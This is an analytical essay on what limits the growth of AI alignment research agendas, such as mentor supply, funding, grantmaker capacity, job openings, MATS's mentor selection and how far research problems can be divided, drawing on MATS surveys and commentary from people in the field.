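
The doubling time of under five years applies to an agenda that has been training people for some time. A new agenda has no earlier trainees to draw on. Suppose it starts with two mentors and the base-case inputs. Its first trainees become mentors after four years, one in training and three more afterward, and until then it can only lose mentors. The expected number of mentors falls to about 1.5 by year three, recovers to 2.1 in year four, and does not pass four until year nine.

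Averages also hide how much luck matters to an agenda of this size. If each of two mentors independently has a 10% chance of leaving every year, the chance that at least one has left after three years is 47% (1 − 0.9^6), and the chance that both have left is about 7%. Two mentors who work for the same company might leave for the same reason, such as a reorganisation. If they always left together, the chance of losing at least one within three years would fall to 27%, but the chance of losing both would rise from 7% to 27%.

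Luck affects training in the same way. If two mentors train eight juniors a year, and each junior has a 10% chance of becoming a mentor in the agenda, 43% of yearly cohorts would produce no mentors. An agenda with twenty mentors has bad years too, but it is very unlikely to lose all its mentors before any replacements arrive.

### New mentors from elsewhere

The model's biggest omission is that people trained elsewhere can join an agenda. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS mentors grew by about 80% a year. With four juniors per mentor and three years to independence, the model allows growth of only 71% a year, even if every trainee becomes a mentor.

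Some of the new mentors must therefore have been experienced researchers who hadn't mentored at MATS before, or recent trainees who began supervising within three years. The count includes occasional co-mentors, so the supply of people who could lead an agenda surely grew more slowly. But the field found dozens of new supervisors in two and a half years, so it does not depend only on people it has trained itself.

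Outside recruitment can also sustain an agenda with poor retention. Suppose an agenda keeps none of its trainees but hires one senior researcher a year. If 10% of its mentors leave each year, it levels off at ten mentors, because at that size one leaves and one arrives each year. The case that a mentor shortage limits growth is therefore strongest for agendas whose methods few outsiders know, and weaker for agendas that could hire an experienced machine-learning researcher and expect them to supervise usefully within months.

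### Why universities have the opposite problem

Universities have long trained researchers by apprenticeship, and in many disciplines they produce far more graduates than they can employ. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) measures this surplus using the basic reproductive number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people one case infects. For professors, it is the average number of PhD students they graduate over a career. In American engineering, this number was 7.8. If the number of academic posts is constant, only one of those graduates can replace the professor, so about 12.8% can get an academic position.

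In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) updated the estimate with data from 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's PhD graduates by the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty, then multiplied by an assumed career of 20 years. The ratio averaged 8.1, which implies that roughly one graduate in eight can get such a post. The ratio ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, although the second figure may be too high because some universities report environmental engineers under another heading.

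The equivalent figure in the growth model is 40 trainees per mentor in the base case. A mentor with a 10% annual chance of leaving stays for about ten years and, training *c* juniors a year, trains *c*/*d* in total. Multiplying by retention gives four successors per mentor, and the growth condition *pc* > *d* means that each mentor must produce more than one successor. Forty trainees is five times the figure for engineering professors, but a fellowship lasts a few months and a doctorate several years, so a mentor of 40 fellows may have given less supervision in total than a professor with eight doctoral students.

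Whether such a system has too few mentors or too many depends on how fast it is trying to grow. Boothby and colleagues found that for every researcher who left American academic science between 1990 and 2010, 1.26 entered. They calculate growth as turnover multiplied by the replacement rate minus one, which gives

0.11 × (1.26 − 1) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3% a year. An alignment agenda growing at that rate would need new mentors equal to 13% of its current number each year, 10% to replace those who leave and 3% to grow. With the base-case inputs it would produce 37%, nearly three times as many as it needed, and many potential mentors would find no opening.

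An agenda that tried to double every year would need new mentors equal to 110% of its current number. Its own training would supply only 5%, because anyone ready to mentor now would have trained when the agenda was much smaller. Kidd says that MATS has doubled every year since it began and that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, is growing at the same rate. At that speed, a shortage of mentors is to be expected even if every mentor supervises well and retention is high. The shortage should ease once growth slows, and the field could then have a surplus like the universities'.

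### Whether more applicants would help

People who think senior mentors set the limit often infer that attracting more applicants can't speed up the field. If every junior needs a fixed amount of a mentor's time, and mentors are already giving all the time they can, each additional applicant just adds one more rejection. The growth model is consistent with this in a sense, because it doesn't include the number of applicants.

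But applicants differ, and a larger pool lets mentors choose people who will stay or who will need less help. If better selection raised retention from 10% to 12% in the base case, growth would rise from 16% to 19% a year. Choosing people who become independent in two years instead of three would raise growth to about 18%. These gains are worthwhile but modest, given that they might require many times as many applicants.

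They also depend on predicting from an application who will be a good mentor several years later. MATS tested some applicants' programming in winter 2023–24, and 40% of those it accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But programming is much easier to test than research taste. If employers often can't tell whether someone is independent after watching them for three months, a mentor reading an application is unlikely to do better.

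Extra applicants can even slow a field down if mentors have to assess them. That winter MATS had 429 applicants and 23 mentors, or nearly 19 applicants per mentor, and more counting those who applied to several. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS could afford programming tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to review every application by hand to decide who would take the tests. At 15 minutes each, 19 applications take almost five hours. One mentor built a careful scoring system and found that it "took a lot of time, without offering huge benefits". Money can solve much of this problem. MATS bought enough tests for the next round, and Kidd describes hiring contractors to do the first screening for mentors who want it.

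Some applicants also need less time from alignment mentors because they learned to do research elsewhere. A student can learn to run a research project during a doctorate under a professor who knows nothing about alignment, and then need to learn only what is specific to an agenda. About 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD, and Kidd says that fellows with research experience do much better on average. Attracting more people like this does speed up a field with few mentors, because people outside the field have already done most of the supervising.

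### Whether a busy mentor is the scarcest resource

Nearly every mentor in the MATS survey said that taking on another fellow would reduce their research time, but this doesn't show that mentor time was the limiting factor. Any mentor with useful work of their own would give the same answer, even in a programme that had plenty of mentors but no money.

Development economists have dealt with a similar confusion about education. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani argue that nobody can identify the binding constraint on a country's growth by examining one input alone. Schooling is valuable, but more of it has not reliably made countries richer. By 2005 Ghana was not far behind Mexico in years of schooling, yet its income per person had stagnated. Thailand expanded schooling less and its income rose enormously. This is partly because many schools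 taught very little, and partly because skilled people need other things, such as firms that can employ them. Mentors likewise need fellows who have stipends, computing power and somewhere to work afterwards.

The same MATS round comes close to a direct test, because each dollar supported more fellows than before. MATS and its partner organisation set the fellows' stipend at $30 an hour, down from $40 the previous summer. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the saving allowed MATS to accept about 18 more fellows, so it would otherwise have had about 45 instead of 63. The mentors who said that each extra fellow would reduce the amount of research they could do supervised the additional fellows anyway, which is further evidence that money limited the intake that winter.

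Other answers from that winter suggest that the sacrifice was often worthwhile. MATS asked mentors and fellows how large a grant they would have accepted in place of their research manager, and how many productive hours the manager had gained them. Among those who reported a gain, the average mentor's answers implied a value of $690 for an hour of their time, and the average fellow's $160. At those rates, a fellow's 40-hour week is worth $6,400, or about nine of the mentor's hours, and fellows reported an average of three hours of contact. The calculation is crude because only about 15 mentors answered the question about grants, mentors also spend time on fellows outside meetings, and the value people put on their own hours may have little to do with what their research is worth. But it shows how taking another fellow can be the right choice even when a mentor truthfully reports a sacrifice.

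Someone who holds the mentor view can reply that 18 extra places in one winter matter little in the long run. A funder can pay for more fellows within months, while a new senior researcher takes years to develop. If money became plentiful, programmes would soon fill their mentors' remaining capacity, and growth would then depend on how many trainees became mentors. This is a reasonable defence, but it turns a claim about the present into a prediction about what would happen with more money. Anyone making it also has to explain why MATS turns away people who apply to mentor. According to a comment on the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. If mentors are the scarcest resource, most of the rejected applicants must have been too inexperienced to supervise well, or have wanted to work on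 agendas that MATS did not think worth expanding.

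## The case that money, places and other people's choices set the limit

MATS has more people who want to mentor than it can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows. Even if MATS had accepted all 87, it could have given them little more than a third of the fellows they wanted.

The imbalance seems to have grown after that. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold. At those rates the number of mentor applications per fellow application rises by 22% a year, whereas a worsening shortage of mentors should make it fall. The falling acceptance rate for mentors also fits this pattern. But two months later Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution lower estimates, about 1.5-fold for mentors and 1.4- to 1.7-fold for fellows, so it is unclear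 which group is growing faster. Kidd also said that MATS had only just begun to advertise and had recently launched its first open round of mentor applications, so some of the new applicants may have been willing to mentor for years without being asked.

MATS chose its minimum ratings for mentors partly to fit the number of fellows it wanted to take, so with 120 places instead of 80 it would presumably have accepted some of the mentor applicants it rejected. Some of the rejected applicants were probably too junior, as a defender of the mentor view would expect. MATS has not published how many scored just below the minimum, which would show how much good mentoring went unused.

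One agenda can also be short of mentors when there is a surplus overall. Interpretability researchers made up a larger share of that winter's mentor applicants than of the mentors MATS accepted, which means much of the surplus was in interpretability. Only months earlier, MATS had written to governance researchers and found few who would mentor.

The best evidence that a lack of money limited mentors is still from winter 2023–24. The MATS executive gave each place it could afford to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable. An experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a newer mentor got a first, but perhaps not an eighth. In the training phase, 15 people worked without a stipend because there was no money to pay them.

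### Money and the people who give it away

Money has since become much easier to find. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who has a grantmaking team there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that the organization expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed a little over $60 million in 2025. The total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

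For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. At those rates, the 143 extra fellows whom mentors wanted in winter 2024–25 would cost about $6.2 million. Housing, offices and staff would add to that, but even three times that amount would be less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving planned to give away in a year. A lack of money in the field therefore no longer explains why would-be mentors go without fellows. Somebody has to decide to spend the money on fellows, and few people have the job of making those decisions.

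In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, but spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. The organisation later closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time looking for founders. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when it hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours also says that there are too few grantmakers, and that the field might soon receive as much philanthropic money each year as it had received in its whole history up to mid-2026.

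All three were encouraging people to become grantmakers, and readers of the Coefficient Giving post raised good objections. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of about 50 grantmakers. If the average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker covers about three organisations, and many of their grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the ratio leaves out everyone who could be working in the field if someone funded them. Finding those people and helping them start takes much longer than approving a renewal. Abramovitch was not convinced, and thought a field with plenty of money and few projects might do better if some grantmakers left to run projects.

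The writer Scott Alexander, who has helped to choose grants for a smaller fund, named five organisations that could usefully absorb an extra $10 million, including MATS. lukeprog gave several possible reasons why an organisation might still need money even if funding is plentiful. It might want to depend less on one funder, its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, its needs might have grown since its last grant, or it might be waiting in the queue. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and could review grantees more often. They would not help an organisation whose plans fell below the bar, because the bar is a judgement about what is worth funding.

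Part of this shortage also resembles the mentor shortage. Coefficient Giving has hired people straight from university who were soon directing large sums, but lukeprog adds that it can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers for them.

### Founders and generalists

Kidd thinks the main constraints are training programmes and founders. In late 2025, applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the AI safety research workforce was growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates lasted three years, applications would grow nearly sixfold and the workforce would not quite double. New organisations would create places for more of those applicants. Kidd argues that too few people start them because research brings more status and often more pay, and because grantmakers have held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately. Kidd acknowledges helping to run an organisation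 of this kind.

One reader answered that anyone who just wants the field to grow can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can already take on large numbers of people. Neel Nanda objected to encouraging inexperienced founders. He argued that founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with no mentor to ask and often no clear feedback, and he struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that Nanda himself had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first invited him to mentor.

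If Nanda is right, the founder shortage is largely another shortage of senior researchers. One person will struggle to both found an organisation and supervise a large stream well, so a senior researcher who leaves mentoring to start an organisation creates jobs in an agenda but at first reduces its mentoring capacity. Kidd's reply is also evidence against the mentor view, since it suggests that programmes can find good mentors among people who do not yet look senior, but it is a single, exceptional case.

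Other people think the scarcest staff are generalists, who run programmes, manage operations, recruit and make grants. Constellation and Kairos, which runs SPAR, expected about seven fellowships to train 300 such people in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships. They estimate that a few hundred people do such work today, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the fellowships are training the two groups in roughly the proportions the field already employs.

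Their evidence from hiring is stronger. Research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts can attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the main requirements. These figures come from experience and anecdotes, and the two organisations published them to announce a residency for 15 to 30 generalists. Even so, the lack of a head of operations can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers it could otherwise pay and supervise, so an agenda with enough mentors may be unable to grow.

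Training juniors may not fill these posts. *AI safety is maturing* cites conversations in which people suggested that there may already be plenty of motivated junior generalists, but too few experienced professionals. An experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas a junior would need years to develop professional judgement. MATS has responded to the demand anyway by adding a track for founders, field-builders and generalists to the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

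### Jobs afterwards and places left empty

Few advertised jobs are open to beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 vacancies taken from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, covers only organisations with public listings, and misses jobs that people get through their contacts.

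A rough calculation suggests that most fellows do not move into newly created jobs. At 25% annual growth, the field would gain 350 people in a year if it now has 1,400, or 1,000 if it has 4,000. Even the larger gain is half the lowest estimate of how many people would finish research fellowships in 2026. Some fellows replace people who leave, some return to a degree or an existing job, and around a fifth do more than one fellowship, so the gap between fellows and new jobs does not equal the number who look for work and fail to find it.

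The calculation can't show that jobs are the binding constraint, because the 25% growth reflects how many people organisations hired, not how many they wanted to hire. Where employers reject juniors because nobody has time to train them, the lack of junior jobs is caused by the mentor shortage. The lack of jobs is a separate constraint only at organisations that could supervise more people than they can hire, such as larger ones with headcount limits.

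Even so, MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and alumni with good jobs were probably more likely to reply. But much of what they valued seems to have been help in getting hired, which matters most when jobs are hard to get.

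Some fellowships, including several in governance, take fewer people than they have room for, despite rejecting nearly everyone who applies. Their organisers may see too few suitable applicants, but how many look suitable depends on how a programme tests them. In MATS (2026), the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. Over three rounds, a programming test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rate only the fellows they admit, most of whom scored well on the test, and this would weaken the correlation even if the test were useful. Selection this imprecise must still reject some people who would have done well, and a programme loses more by rejecting them when it has empty places.

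MATS had no shortage of acceptable applicants for summer 2026. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, streams put 189 of them on their ranked lists, and 126 received offers. The other 63 on those lists were waitlisted. If mentors listed only people they were willing to supervise, MATS had 50% more acceptable applicants than offers. It is unclear from these figures whether more money would have let those 63 people in or whether their prospective mentors already had as many people as they could supervise.

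### How MATS divides places among agendas

The bottlenecks described so far affect the size of the field. Which agendas grow depends on who gets the places, and at MATS that decision begins with the choice of mentors.

For winter 2024–25, people applying to be MATS mentors described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they expected to accept. To judge the applications, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These advisers came from non-profits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. Most concentrated on applicants in their own areas. The median application had four reviews, and all but one had at least three.

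The advisers scored applicants out of 10 and recommended how many fellows each should have. MATS averaged the scores, taking into account the advisers' confidence and conflicts of interest. It generally accepted applicants who scored 7 or more. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its advisers of shared biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. It then decided how many fellows each successful applicant would get.

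A cut-off makes small differences in opinion matter more. Suppose advisers' scores for an applicant typically vary by 1.5 points around the true average. The average of four scores then has a standard error of 1.5/√4 = 0.75, so an applicant whose true average is 7.5 has about a one in four chance of scoring below 7. These random differences mostly even out over an agenda with many applicants, but opinions that the advisers share do not. If they all take off one point because they doubt an agenda, every 7.5 in it becomes a 6.5, and those mentors depend on MATS choosing them for variety.

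MATS had started to change the balance between areas a round earlier. In winter 2023–24, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability and 17% was on oversight and control. For summer 2024, MATS planned 35% and 27%. Because the summer round was larger, interpretability would still grow from about 28 fellows to 32, while oversight and control would grow from about 11 to 24. Interpretability still attracted the most interest from both applicants and potential mentors, so a shortage of either in that area cannot explain why oversight and control was set to grow so much faster. MATS attributed the change to its available mentors and its research priorities.

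The winter 2024–25 advisers influenced selection in the same way. MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, and relatively many of the applicants from oversight and control and from evaluations, which test what AI models can do. The accepted interpretability mentors had larger streams, which partly made up for this.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that by January 2026 the committee had grown to between 20 and 40 people and its ratings mainly determined the mix of tracks. Governance had kept about the same share of the programme for two years. Its researchers tended to get low ratings even though many committee members worked on governance, and Kidd suggested that good governance research may be harder to do. MATS also saw less need to expand in an area where other programmes were larger. A lack of willing mentors was therefore no longer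 the only limit on governance at MATS, because low ratings were also limiting it.

### What funders, employers and applicants prefer

Funders influence agendas before anyone applies for funding. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, who funds technical research at Coefficient Giving and spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. Mendel writes calls that describe the research the organisation wants, suggests agendas to promising researchers, and steers applicants towards different or more ambitious projects. A researcher who could have led one agenda may end up working on another because a funder suggested it. Funders can also create mentoring capacity. In 2019, the organisation that became Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, whose first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

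A company that pays for a fellowship can choose the research topics more directly. The priority areas of OpenAI's pilot include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, and the company says it is especially interested in empirical work. Someone with a mathematical theory of trust could apply, but would have reason to expect more interest elsewhere.

Employers influence trainees' choice of agenda through pay as well as vacancies. Kidd, citing figures from memory, said a junior software engineer at a leading AI company earned around $350,000, while research scientists at FAR.AI earned $100,000 to $170,000. Trainees on agendas that companies staff heavily can therefore go on to much better-paid jobs. In the survey MATS ran before its winter 2023–24 career fair, the three employers fellows most wanted to meet were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One reader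 thought MATS had partly caused this by choosing mentors and fellows whose interests matched those companies. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, thought the preference was sensible because so many fellows worked on interpretability and the companies had some of the best teams for it.

Prospective employers also affect what fellows do during the programme. One MATS mentor said they wanted fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, but knew that a project others could easily assess would help the fellows' careers more. This mentor had started selecting people who would be happy to think for three months without much to show for it, though few applicants who need a job afterwards can take that risk.

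Applicants strongly prefer some projects to others. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Well-known mentors and prestigious organisations usually attract the most. Mentors working on an established agenda can therefore choose among hundreds of people, while those working on a new one have to take whoever applies. SPAR tries to correct this by putting a badge on projects with few applications. Its advice to apply widely also helps spread applications across projects. Among people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten, though people who applied to more projects may also have been better qualified.

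MATS published the equivalent figures for its tracks in summer 2026. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the same person may be counted in more than one row.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

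About 76% of all applicants chose the empirical track, as did 85% of those who received offers. For theory, the shares were 31% and 29%. The programme's mix is therefore close to what its applicants asked for, with a modest tilt towards empirical work. But applicants know roughly what MATS offers before they apply. Some who chose both theory and empirical work may have received offers from empirical streams, so the number of places for theorists could be well below 36.

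Popularity matters less than SPAR's figures suggest if applicants will settle for another stream. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 applicants who accepted offers. Of these, 61% went to one of their top three choices, including 37% who went to their first. Another 22% went to a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the remaining 17% to one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list. Less popular mentors can evidently recruit people whose first choice was someone else.

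Applicants' skills limit this flexibility. MATS found that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and the ability to work with people. An applicant turned away from a crowded interpretability stream may therefore lack the skills needed for a control stream that has open places.

### The mentors MATS did not keep

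Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, sharply criticized these choices in a comment on Kidd's essay. Gillen argued that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem because they tend to switch to an easier one that turns out not to matter. In Gillen's view, MATS had replaced nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment with many who worked on "useless but easy problems".

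Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, who both did important research. Both also had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research programme, and one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Kidd called the decision tough and said MATS had based it on advice from its committee, including experts in the mentors' field, and on feedback from the mentors' former fellows. MATS had offered to help both mentors hire.

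Gillen agreed that the complaint was about those two people, admitted he knew none of the details, and called MATS the best-run organisation he had come across. But he did not accept the committee as a defence. He thought most of the field was wrong about which problems matter, and that Kidd was responsible for doing better than the field.

The two cases are evidence against a simple mentor shortage, since both people had mentored before and lost their places because of a decision about their work. The cases are only weak evidence that a lack of places held back their agendas, because one person may not have wanted the kind of junior that MATS trains, and both had another source of support. Gillen's objection to the committee applies more widely, since an agenda that most researchers think is mistaken will get low scores from a committee that represents them, however many mentors the agenda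 has. MATS can keep such an agenda going by choosing a few mentors for variety, but those few places would not let it grow as fast as an agenda the committee likes.

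## The case that the research problem itself sets the limit

An agenda can have mentors, money and jobs and still have little for a newcomer to do. On this view, an agenda grows when its central problem divides into projects that a beginner can finish in a few months, with feedback clear enough to learn from. It stays small when progress depends on one person understanding a long series of connected ideas, because that person can't hand off part of the work. If so, agendas differ in size mainly because their problems differ, and more funding or better mentoring would do little to change that.

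### Dividing the work

The classic account of this difficulty comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks attacked the habit of measuring a job in "man-months", as if people and months were interchangeable. They are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and get on with it without talking to each other, as in reaping wheat. Pregnancy can't be divided at all, and takes nine months however many women take part. Software falls between the two. Every new worker needs training, which costs the same for each person. If everyone's part also has to fit with everyone else's, *n* people form

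*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs who have to keep in touch. Three people form three pairs, four form six, and eight form 28.

Brooks gives the example of three people with four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so their manager adds two people to finish in the two months left. One of the original three spends a month training the two newcomers, so the project loses a month of work from each of them and from the trainer. The team also has to divide the job again, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. The project ends up as late as if nobody had joined.

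A similar calculation applies to a research team. Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and that any two people whose work is linked spend two hours a week coordinating. In a team of *n* people whose work is all linked, each person coordinates with *n* − 1 colleagues, and the team has *n*(40 − 2(*n* − 1)) hours a week left for research. If the juniors have separate projects, each coordinates only with the mentor.

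| Team size, with one mentor | Pairs if all work is linked | Research hours a week | Pairs if projects are separate | Research hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 108 | 2 | 112 |
| 6 | 15 | 180 | 5 | 220 |
| 11 | 55 | 220 | 10 | 400 |
| 16 | 120 | 160 | 15 | 580 |
| 21 | 210 | 0 | 20 | 760 |

The linked team does the most research with 10 or 11 people, and anyone who joins after that reduces the total. With separate projects, each junior adds 36 hours until there are 20 of them and the mentor has no time left. Real teams limit the loss from adding people by meeting in groups or splitting into smaller teams. But the calculation shows that a mentor shortage matters most where the work divides easily. A linked team may stop benefiting from new people long before its mentor runs out of time.

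### An experiment and a definition

The work on subliminal learning, in which one model's preference for owls passed to another through sequences of numbers, is easy to divide among fellows. One could repeat the experiment with a different preference, another could filter the numbers more strictly, and a third could try an open model, whose weights anyone can download. None would have to wait for the others. Each could compare the result with a model trained on numbers from a source without the preference. They would know within days or weeks whether the preference had spread, and either result would be a finding.

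A step in an unfinished theory is different because the definitions it depends on may still change. Dovetail (2025), a small group working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave, suggested that a fellow might try to formalise "the fragility of value". This is the idea that an AI pursuing almost everything people care about, but missing one part, could still produce a future people would find worthless. Before anyone can prove or disprove this, somebody has to define value, what it means to miss a part of it, and how bad the result must be. A colleague who starts on the proof early may have to throw it away when the definitions change. If the proof fails, the claim may be false, the definitions may be poor, or the mathematician may have missed something.

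In the essay *Agent foundations*, a researcher in the field writes that the research is harder because they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. Faster proofs would only partly solve this problem, because it arises before the mathematics begins.

Theory is not always hard to divide, however. Dovetail also suggested extending a published theorem from a single time step to several, which one person could do alone. An experimental agenda can also be hard to divide, even when its experiments are separate, if only one or two people understand which of them would bear on the central question.

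### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, partly to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues) draws on these interviews to describe three types of researcher. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, link theory with experiments and use their own theoretical models to decide what is worth testing. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, make progress by running many experiments and learning quickly from the results. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

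| Organisation in 2024 | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10–30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Iterators train quickly because they can do useful work while they learn. Those with proven technical ability, a problem to solve and colleagues to ask can become useful fairly soon, though a recruit from another field might need six months or more of preparation. Connectors first have to absorb many competing ideas about how AI could go wrong. They improve by arguing about these ideas with experienced people, who have little spare time, and they may produce almost nothing for a long while. They are also harder to identify than Iterators, whose ability can largely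 be judged from a CV or a programming test. The most widely accepted way to recognise a promising Connector was for several experts to talk with them over weeks.

Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and hired others to pursue it. They seldom wanted another Connector, because they already had more ideas than they could test and a newcomer with a different vision would have diverted them from their own. One interviewee said new ideas would have to be very good, since many would-be thinkers had poor ones. An additional Connector may therefore start a new agenda instead of enlarging an existing one, so the field can gain senior researchers without any single agenda growing.

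yams and colleagues concluded that the claim about research leaders was only partly accurate. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than original insight. In a comment on MATS's copy of the report, yams added that a typical request was for 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to supervise them and only one or two Connectors. yams thought that each of their agendas could probably take more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money. Problem structure was clearly not what limited those agendas. They needed people who could supervise, though many of those people did not need the research taste to lead an agenda.

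A reader objected that the hundredth person on an agenda would find most of the easy problems gone. yams agreed that returns diminish but thought most agendas were far from that point. yams expected five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector to achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators would.

These interviews are weak evidence about the research problems. They were anonymous, and MATS published its own summary of the consensus without counting how many people held each view. Funders may also have caused the low demand for Connectors, because they wanted independent researchers to work on a few established directions instead of proposing new ones. Universities valued Connectors more than companies or small organisations did.

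In Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025, technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Teichman later wrote that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of the two types, or for Iterators with exceptional research taste. MATS had not checked how well the 2024 report's predictions held up, and the people interviewed in 2024 had disagreed about what the field would need. But the reasoning about Connectors is plausible. If AI makes experiments easier to run, the hard-to-divide work of deciding what to test will account for more of what holds an agenda back.

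### How long theorists say their agendas take to learn

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, wrote a retrospective on an earlier Dovetail fellowship that had four fellows. The fellows did about 1,000 hours of paid work and wrote four explanations of existing ideas and two posts with small original results, but no papers. As in a previous project Altair led, newcomers needed about three months to learn the background, which took up nearly the whole programme. Altair contrasted this with fellowships where someone can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse an experiment in three months. Those projects often lead to a coherent paper even when the result is surprising.

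In its later call for applicants, Dovetail gave a shorter estimate. It said that people took about six weeks to understand how the main concepts related to the research problems, and longer than the fellowship's ten weeks to get results. Two leaders planned to supervise four to six people, or two to three each, and meet them two to five times a week. Many fellowships promise only one meeting a week.

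It is hard to tell how much the research problem itself explains the lack of papers. Altair said it was partly a matter of skill, since other researchers had produced similar results in three months, whereas Altair had not produced one in three years. Altair also couldn't keep up with four fellows' technical projects, despite having assigned them, and regretted not having more of the fellows work together. A more experienced mentor might have got further with the same fellows.

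Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist, thinks mathematical alignment research can be divided among researchers. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to build a mathematical theory of learning agents and use it to align AI. Kosoy (2025) wrote in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* that the agenda had many directions ready to advance in parallel and needed more researchers. The post listed nine possible topics. A typical participant would spend three months explaining an existing idea more rigorously and perhaps proving some basic results about it.

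Kosoy had a reason to make the agenda sound ready for newcomers, but the list is still evidence that some of the agenda's work could be divided. The programme would have taken only two to four people and required each to have already proved original theorems, so mathematics departments would have done the slowest part of the training. Early interest was modest, and Kosoy eventually cancelled the programme for lack of funding. A shortage of money, and perhaps of suitable applicants, therefore limited the agenda's growth before the structure of its problem could.

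None of these estimates measures how long a fellow takes to become an independent researcher. A fellow who understands the background after six weeks may still need years of experience before they can choose research directions and supervise others.

### Problems that become easier to divide

How far researchers can divide a problem may change as they work on it. When ARC, the Alignment Research Center, advertised for theoretical researchers in 2023, it had reached concrete problems in mathematics and computer science, so it was keen to hire people with that background even if they had never worked on alignment. The team broke problems into smaller ones, which researchers mostly worked on alone, checking in with an adviser about twice a week. ARC thought a few of the problems were self-contained enough for public prizes. Researchers had needed years of less orderly thinking to reach problems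 that an outsider could solve independently.

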